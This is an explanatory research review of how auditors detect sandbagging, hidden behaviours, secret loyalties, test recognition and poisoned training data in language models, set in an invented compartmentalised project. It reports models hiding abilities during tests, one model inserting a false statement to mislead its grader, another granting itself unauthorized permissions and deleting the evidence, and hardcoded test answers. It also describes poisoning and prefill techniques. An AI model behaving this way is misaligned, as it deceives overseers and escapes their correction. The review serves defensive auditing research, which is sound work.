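The models in Che and colleagues' tests were not trying to hide anything from the testers. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the harder problem of sandbagging, in which a model conceals an ability during a test. In their auditing game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, hard science questions and noughts and crosses.

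Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar scored like a much smaller model on most tasks, and Oak did so only on the hacking exercises. Both did better when a particular signal appeared in the input, so they still had the ability. The other three were not sandbagging, but the red team had tried to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

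The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the five models and wasn't allowed to compare them with one another, but it could compare each one with a small model it knew to be honest. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each of the two sandbaggers and at most 50% to each honest model, with clear evidence.

In phase one, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. The team got no feedback on its performance between the two phases.

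| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |

The blue team got one of the five models right in phase one and two in phase two. It would have got three right by calling all five honest. After phase one, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team's probabilities were probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded extreme answers.

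Transcripts and prompts misled the team most. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weak model's ordinary mistakes, while the honest models' odd habits looked like sabotage. The team expected a well-chosen prompt to raise a sandbagger's score much more than an honest model's, but some honest models gained more than Cedar, even from prompts unrelated to the task.

The probes did better. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks and more consistent than any other model's. If the team had relied on the probes, its predictions would have been somewhat better, but it had several reasons to doubt them. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Oak's last-layer probe produced a pattern that nobody could interpret. To check the probes, the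 team prompted each model to underperform and looked for a rise in the deception score. The score from Oak's last-layer probe didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe.

In phase two, the team trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and measured how much it improved on the rest of the task. Cedar's large gains revealed that it was hiding ability. But the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its probability that Oak was hiding ability from 93% to 49%, so the extra access changed a correct answer to a wrong one. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by 35 percentage points. That result would probably have convinced the blue team, but it overstated how much ability Oak was hiding, since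 Oak's signal raised its score by only 13 points.

A single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted small model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the demonstrated moves. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for someone who needs to know how dangerous a model is, but it doesn't show whether the model tends to hide things.

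The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they already knew the answers. Both sandbaggers had active features for programming errors, hedging and refusals. But the red team had made both from an honest model, and that model's most active feature was about declining unethical requests, even though the model had declined nothing. The researchers remain divided on whether the method would have helped.

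The game had other limits, most of which Taylor and colleagues set out themselves:

- The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning and be easier to catch. It might also resist fine-tuning, for example by doing well whenever it seemed to be in training and continuing to hide its ability elsewhere.
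- The tasks had clear right answers. For open-ended work such as research, testers may have no correct demonstration to train on.
- Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and the game had only one blue team. Ten models, counting those in a practice round, are too few to estimate how often any method works.
- The red team was not allowed to train its models against probes, so the game may overstate how well probes would do against a developer who did.

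In the practice round, the red team made only a token effort to deceive. The blue team spent 40 person-hours, caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none. A secret project testing its own model would usually have nobody trying to mislead it, so its situation might be closer to the practice round, unless the model itself was trying to deceive its testers.

### Permission to read and permission to train

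The blue team had copies of the weights in both phases. In phase one, the rules didn't let it train the models or use gradients, and it missed Cedar, which fine-tuning then exposed. A project could give staff an interface that returns only activations, which would not let them train the model, and describe this as access to the model's internals.

Security officers would have reasons to let evaluators read activations but not fine-tune the model. Every fine-tuned copy is a new set of weights to guard, and a copy trained to show its full abilities may also have lost its refusals. Fine-tuning also uses computing power that the project's engineers want. Reading activations through an interface creates no new copy of the model, but some methods of interpreting them do. A probe or a sparse autoencoder can be trained on saved activations, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method requires training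 two modified copies of the model.

The invented project also has trouble with fine-tuning, because effective fine-tuning needs an example from the task on which the model may be hiding an ability. Training Oak on other tasks revealed nothing. The testing compartment has the secret tests but can't train the model, and the training compartment doesn't have the tests. Its staff could make up substitute tasks, which would expose a model like Cedar but probably miss one like Oak. The evaluators could solve this with little loss by giving the training staff one solved problem from each test, but they would need to know that the staff wanted it, and a security officer would have to approve the exchange.

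### When a model recognises a test

Access to the weights can also help testers find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Testers who see only the replies can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test", but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 with their method for describing activations. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses. An automated grader then checked the descriptions for references to a test, and the transcript counted as showing test recognition if any description contained one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time.

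They ran this on 16 evaluations from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic publishes with its models. Test recognition appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the rate as 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

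One of the evaluations puts the model in a simulated company, where it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and tests whether it will blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, the model declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Someone reading only the transcript might have taken the refusal as stronger evidence of good behaviour than it was.

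Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure of test recognition indirectly, because nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested. They computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that mentions testing and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding this difference to the activations while the model ran, a technique called steering, raised measured recognition on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured recognition. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. Measured recognition fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

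The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. They depend on the number of tokens sampled, and the method can miss cases where the model recognizes a test. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected recognition less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the 50 sampled tokens often didn't include the passage where the model did so. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. With so few sessions, the true rate of such flags could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. A rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation may therefore be no higher than this background rate, but 26% is probably above it.

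Testers without the weights can ask the model afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question may lead the model to put together clues it hadn't combined at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie. Testers can also change the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose replies contain a particular marker more often when it appears to be under test. Adding a statement that the situation was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero, and prompts worked better than steering. But the researchers could use the marker to check whether a prompt had worked. Real models have no such marker, so testers using prompts alone would have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

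With the weights, testers can suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in a section of the model's system card in February 2026. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Other evaluations changed little. One explanation is that the model is somewhat more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic also suggested that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would ask this in real use too, and suppressing it in testing would make the model look worse than it is.

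Steering is a crude tool. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards test recognition made open models mention tests more often, but the effect was much stronger in one version of Olmo 3 than in a larger one. Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty replies when steered too strongly. A change in behaviour under strong steering may therefore come from damage to the model rather than from test recognition.

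Models also appear to reason silently about how their work will be graded. In training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain this, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 calls the rates of test recognition and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized".

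Anthropic's own staff made these measurements on the company's own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique by an outside reader, argues that the company still underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It also warns that automated graders from the same family as the model may share its assumptions. Descriptions of activations written by a copy of the model could have the same problem. The critic could raise these points because Anthropic had published the card. In a secret project, only cleared staff could read such a report.

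## What do evaluators with the weights still miss?

The ten people in the invented project's training compartment can do everything its twenty testers can, because anyone with the weights can also type prompts, so they should find at least as many problems. Since late 2025, several groups of researchers have tested this by hiding something in a model, giving investigators different tools, and counting how often they found it. Investigators sometimes did better with tools that read activations, sometimes the same, and sometimes worse.

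### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some copies flattered users, some favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some made up citations about AI safety. The researchers trained half of the copies on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained every copy not to admit the behaviour under questioning. The milder method used examples of answers that admitted nothing, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. They used all four combinations of these training methods for each behaviour, producing 56 models.

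The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test and add to that model's standing instructions, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to stop and make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

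| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Many varied messages written in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods, with the investigator writing each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

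The model under test writes the user's side of the conversation. For each of the three best tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 prompts at once, and the investigator received all the results.

Five of the tools needed access to the model's internals: two that steered the model, one that listed sparse autoencoder features, a logit lens, which showed the next words a middle layer already predicted, and an activation oracle, a separate model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught with documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models taught with conversations and given the milder training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that had the harsher training.

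Text completion, the winning tool, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models taught with documents, probably because a model that learned its behaviour from documents tends to reveal it when it writes one. On models taught with conversations, the gains were modest. On those that also had the harsher training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Average success across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A real project might not be able to count on text completion working as well, because nobody knows which of these kinds a future frontier model would resemble.

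All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. The investigator also had ten guesses and a judge who knew the answer. A secret project would have to check each guess itself, without knowing whether there was anything to find.

### Scepticism and favouritism

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the version taught with documents and given the milder training, the investigator found it by chat alone in one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in eight, and with the activation oracle in 14. The autoencoders' list of active features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator kept asking about AI policy until the bias showed. White-box tools are supposed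 to help by suggesting what to ask in this way. But the investigator also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with text completion, and in as many with supplied openings, so it didn't need the weights.

Another planted behaviour was favouritism, in which the model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model wrote messages in the user's role, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the model taught with documents and 14 of 16 on the one taught with conversations, both of which had the milder training.

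The tools that read activations probably missed the favouritism because Sheshadri and colleagues recorded activations on 50 fixed prompts, and the investigator couldn't choose others. If none of the prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the model may have computed nothing about Anthropic researchers. The comparison was also uneven, because the helper model in the best black-box tools wrote new prompts to follow up the investigator's hints. A skilled interpretability researcher using the activation tools would also choose new prompts.

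### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the tools without the investigator, by having a model judge whether a tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator sometimes barely used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could supply the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. The helper model made up for this by readily writing many varied prompts.

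Some tools misled the investigator. When it had summaries of automated conversations to read, it asked the model about a third as many questions as in chat-only runs. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to pursue ideas from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these up.

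The investigator also misread good evidence. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, hardcoded the expected test answers and presented the code as a solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

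People make similar mistakes. In the sandbagging game, the human team's probes pointed to Cedar, but the team doubted them. Better presentation can narrow the gap, but it takes work. Sheshadri and colleagues built several filters for their white-box tools and tuned the filters on 12 models whose hidden behaviours they knew. A secret project would also need such practice models, and in the invented project only the training compartment could make them.

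### What a locked-down interface refuses

Sheshadri and colleagues count their three best tools as black-box because the tools only send and read text. But none of the three works through a finished chat product with a fixed template. Text completion requires bypassing the template, writing in the user's role requires control over whose turn the template marks, and supplying the opening of a reply requires control over the reply.

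A tester limited to the chat product and a tester with raw completion both have black-box access under Casper and colleagues' definition. In AuditBench, the difference between them was as much as 22.5 points, more than any white-box tool added on average. In the invented project, the twenty testers would have roughly the chat-only set-up, and security officers could give them raw completion without giving anyone access to the weights.

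The officers might still say no, because supplying the opening words of a reply is a known way around a model's refusals. Free completion also tends to bring out what the model learned in training. That is probably why it worked so well here, but it would add to the officers' worry about classified training data reaching testers without the clearance.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had earlier compared the two kinds of access on a narrower task. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and the third gave advice that fitted the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller model acted as the auditor and guessed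 the secret from a reply, with or without a tool.

When the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly, the best methods were supplying the opening of the model's reply and having the model write the user's next message. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Reading activations also helped with those two secrets, but less. Almost every method failed on the secret word, although asking for it in another language improved the results.

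Cywiński and colleagues' explanation for the weaker white-box results is that a model can refuse to name a secret without using it, so the secret may not appear in the model's activations. On ordinary questions, where the model needed the secret to answer well, the auditor usually guessed the secret much better with the logit lens or sparse autoencoders than from the reply alone.

An earlier draft of the same paper shows how planting a secret in a model can make white-box tools look better than they are. The researchers had trained two of the three kinds of model only on examples connected to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret in general, so the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

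### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool may find a behaviour that the investigator could have found by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and describe an experiment they built to remove it. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car described by ten facts. The decisions followed hidden rules, each depending on one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them falsely, and a third got no training in explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

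| What the investigator had | True explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also the best gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when it told the truth. When it didn't, gradients added about four or five points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable improvement. On the hardest rules, every method scored around 60%, not much better than guessing. The margin of error is about two points.

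Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can contribute. Let *D* be the decisions that the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the amount of information that *W* gives about *Y* to someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. By the left-hand side, an ideal investigator never loses by having another tool, which is the intuition behind giving testers more access. By the right-hand side, the tool adds nothing if its output only repeats what the investigator could learn by asking. AuditBench's investigator lost ground with some tools because it was far from ideal.

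Gradients did better because they measure how much the decision would change if a fact changed. The other tools mostly showed which facts the model was processing, whether or not they affected its decision. If a project's interface returned activations but no gradients, evaluators could have used the methods that failed in this experiment but not the one that worked.

### Looking without a hypothesis

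Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions of activations need no examples in advance, but somebody has to decide which texts to run them on and what in their output is worth pursuing. This is expensive for a long transcript. To save money, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. The best length for the stretch depended on what they were looking for. A model's secret word showed up mostly at the start of its reply, so longer stretches made it harder to find. Signs that the model knew it was inventing a record were spread through the invented passage, so longer stretches helped until they ran past its end.

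Testers who can train the model can also train it to describe its own habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known quirk, and then trained one small add-on that caused all of them to state their quirks when asked. When they attached it to the AuditBench models, which were not among its training examples, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best other white-box tool. These figures don't exactly match AuditBench's current ones because Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in some of their training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Still, a method that needs the weights at least matched the best black-box tool.

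The add-on is less useful for finding the purpose behind a set of habits. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored it during training. The model reported 16 of them with the add-on and two without it, but it never reported trying to please the scoring system. With the add-on, the two models from the sandbagging game reported some kind of sandbagging in 33% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging, so a tester with one unfamiliar model would have trouble interpreting its replies.

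The method also depends on having a version of the model without the hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues trained the add-on on a base model that already had one of two AuditBench behaviours. The model then reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of replies, compared with 22% to 26% when they had planted it afterwards. A project that trains one large model from scratch may have the same problem, since an unwanted behaviour could form at any stage. *WaXup* (2026) improves the training by blending the quirky copies into new ones, but it too reports little gain when the tested models seem too different from the training examples.

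*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive way to find hidden behaviours. The researchers adjusted a limited number of a model's weights on a small, fixed set of examples, and hidden behaviours surfaced even though the examples didn't contain the trigger or closely match the behaviour. They tested this in controlled settings and left comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

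### Does this settle the argument about access?

AuditBench seems to support Cen and Alur over Casper and colleagues in their dispute about how often auditors need more than black-box access. But it tested only part of what white-box access allows, so its results are better evidence about reading activations than about having the weights. Its investigator could read and steer activations, but couldn't fine-tune the model or use gradients to search for inputs. Fine-tuning exposed hidden abilities in Che and colleagues' tests and in the sandbagging game.

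A stronger investigator might also have got more out of the tools than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report some evidence against this. They gave three activation-reading tools to much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no benefit from any of the tools, even after another strong model had spent a night trying to improve how the investigator used them.

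Karvonen and colleagues also studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected ordinary models' replies to real users' prompts and had an AI agent pick out odd ones. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The researchers asked an investigator to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and written descriptions of activations didn't improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes one such game, about a model whose hidden motivation led it to put chocolate into every recipe.

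The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but only 0.6% of the written descriptions for changes that mattered stated that one caused the other. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem when they tried to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

A tester with only black-box access is well placed to answer this kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can change the prompt and see what happens, and their agent did so for one or two dollars per behaviour. But they studied behaviour that was already visible in the replies. They didn't test whether the tools help to find behaviour that doesn't show in the replies, which is the main reason a project would want them.

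Results from small open models may not carry over to frontier models. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B guessed the native language of an essay's writer better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the descriptions had less to add. A stronger model may be able to report more of what it knows. It may also be better at hiding things, which would make asking it less reliable and reading its activations more valuable.

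The best evidence for that second possibility comes from Anthropic's own testing. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself unauthorized permissions, then deleted the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the method as deliberately made to look harmless. But Bazzani and Mossing mention no second team that had only the transcript, so the case doesn't show whether a careful reader of the transcript would have drawn the same conclusion.

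## What do training data and checkpoints show that the finished model does not?

The investigators in these experiments could always study a finished model, though not always its weights, while the ten people in the hypothetical project's data compartment have only the data. Some flaws are much easier to find in the data than in the finished model, but at least one kind leaves no sign that someone reading the data could notice.

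### A loyalty that questioning missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden loyalty to one person. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. With everyone else, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

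Each model showed the behaviour in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met these conditions, in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme, and in at most 1% where an extreme user supported a different politician.

The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model directly whom it served, supplied the opening words of its answer, supplied the opening of a private planning note, had it continue text without the chat template, or had it write the user's messages as well as its own. They tried each technique 30 times on each model, at five levels of background knowledge, and checked every apparent success by hand. The table adds up the results for the three model sizes.

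| What the auditors knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty | Best technique on any one model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| The kind of user who sets the loyalty off | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 21 of 450 | 17% |
| Both | 52 of 450 | 33% |

Knowing only the kind of user didn't help the auditors, presumably because a prompt that leaves out the politician doesn't trigger the behaviour. Knowing the politician helped a little. Lamerton and Roger also trained a cruder model without the examples that taught the others when to refuse. An automated judge counted 19 of 100 conversations about the wrong politician in which this model encouraged extreme users, though the judge may have counted too many. Auditors using the five techniques still found nothing in this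 model until they had the right politician's name.

Text completion and supplied openings failed here, although they were among the best tools in AuditBench. But this effort was smaller, with only ten hand-written prompts for each technique.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, did no better at the lower levels. When the researchers told it the politician and the kind of user, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, so an auditor without a comparison could easily mistake an ordinary model for one trained to be loyal.

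The researchers solved this by repeating the audit with other politicians' names. On the medium-sized model, the five techniques succeeded in 18% of attempts with the right name and 4% to 8% with each of four others. Testers can therefore check a specific suspicion, but they can't easily search without one, because every combination of person and condition needs its own set of conversations. With 200 public figures, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, they would need 80,000 conversations, and the list might not include the right person.

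### What a reader of the data found

Lamerton and Roger then looked at the training data. They mixed the loyalty conversations into real users' chats at three levels of dilution and trained a model on each mixture. They also drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Haiku's instructions didn't mention loyalty or politicians. Precision is the share of conversations rated 5 that were poisoned, meaning planted by the researchers.

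| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision fell by more than half as the researchers diluted the data, but the monitor raised two false alarms in every sample, or about 2% of the ordinary chats. The diluted samples contained fewer poisoned conversations to find, and the monitor did not obviously get worse at recognizing them. All these percentages are rough because so few conversations were rated 5.

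At these levels, low precision hardly matters, since a person can read three conversations in a few minutes. Lamerton and Roger say that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. When the poisoned data is much more diluted, false alarms become the main problem. If one conversation in 1,000 were poisoned and the monitor kept the same error rates, it would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and more than 2,000 innocent ones in a sample of 100,000.

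The data in this experiment were also easy to recognise as bad, because they showed an assistant urging people to commit crimes. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might produce data that a monitor accepts. They planted the loyalty themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how likely such a loyalty is to arise in a real project.

### What the data staff would need to pass on

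In the invented project, the twenty testers would miss this loyalty because they have no reason to try the politician's name. The data staff could come across it in an afternoon. They would see the name, the kind of user and the kind of advice, which are the details needed to write queries that reveal the loyalty, but they have no model to query.

Telling the testers the name might not be enough. The models trained on diluted data showed the behaviour in 56% to 65% of conversations that followed the pattern of the poisoned ones. Yet when the auditors knew both the politician and the kind of user, the five techniques succeeded in only 0.7% to 4% of attempts on these models. The written description of the trigger evidently left out something that the conversations contained. The data staff should therefore send some of the flagged conversations directly to the testers, who could continue or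 rewrite them, since the monthly summary to the director would probably reduce them to a sentence.

The data staff may also think that deleting the flagged conversations solves the problem, since their job is to filter. The testers still need to hear about the poisoned data, because a filter can miss much of it. Haiku gave its top rating to only 9 of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations expected in the three samples. A filter that removed only those 9 would leave more than half in the data, and the most diluted mixture still produced a loyal model.

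### Small numbers of poisoned documents

*AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of backdoors and secret loyalties, identifies poisoned training data as the main way to plant either one. It gives other routes lower priority because they are easier to detect. Poisoned data can enter during pre-training, when the model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text, or during the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

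Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attack on pre-training needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, and a successful attack made the model write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

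Anyone who opened one of these documents would see that something was wrong, but few readers would come across one. The largest model's training data had 260 billion tokens, with about one poisoned document per billion tokens. By the same sampling arithmetic that applies to queries, a reader would have to read about three billion randomly chosen tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ten people reading full time would need more than seven years to read that much.

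An AI monitor could read that much, but if documents average 1,000 tokens and it matched Haiku's 2% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 60,000 clean documents along with the three or so poisoned ones. A program that searched for one odd phrase recurring before nonsense would do better, but somebody would have to suspect that pattern first, and a different backdoor might not produce nonsense.

More elaborate behaviour seems to need more poisoned data, which makes the poisoning easier to find. Lamerton and Roger trained one model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The secret loyalty they trained needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. *AI Integrity* also doubts that poisoned pre-training data can create a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes than such an indirect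 method allows.

If so, the project should read its later training data most closely. Those sets are often small enough to read in full. Ten people each reading 60 conversations a day could read 60,000 in about 100 working days, and a monitor could do it much faster. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in these later stages, so adding clean data is a poor substitute for reading the data.

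### Traits that leave nothing to read

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

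In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers chose "cat" in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

Reading the data would not reveal this, since a person or an AI monitor would see only lists of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that standard data audits would miss the signal, and suggest examining each example's gradient instead. When they biased a teacher model by altering its activations in a chosen direction, the gradients of its number lists correlated with that direction. This check might work on other data, but it requires access to the training examples and the weights together, and the invented project keeps them in separate compartments.

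Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised some doubt about whether the effect was robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they traced it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that can change the weights only along a limited number of directions. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at an intermediate number of directions and vanished when they adjusted all the weights freely.

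Feng and colleagues reran the comparison with the best learning rate for each setting, which controls the size of each adjustment. The peak disappeared, and the most restricted training passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student restricted to one direction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could change freely. With 500,000 lists, the unrestricted student also picked up the trait strongly. Their account is probably better than the earlier one, because they reproduced the earlier result and then explained it.

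The same data can therefore be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, and Feng and colleagues advise anyone auditing model-written data to consider how developers will use it. To do that, the data staff would need to know the training settings, which the other compartment holds.

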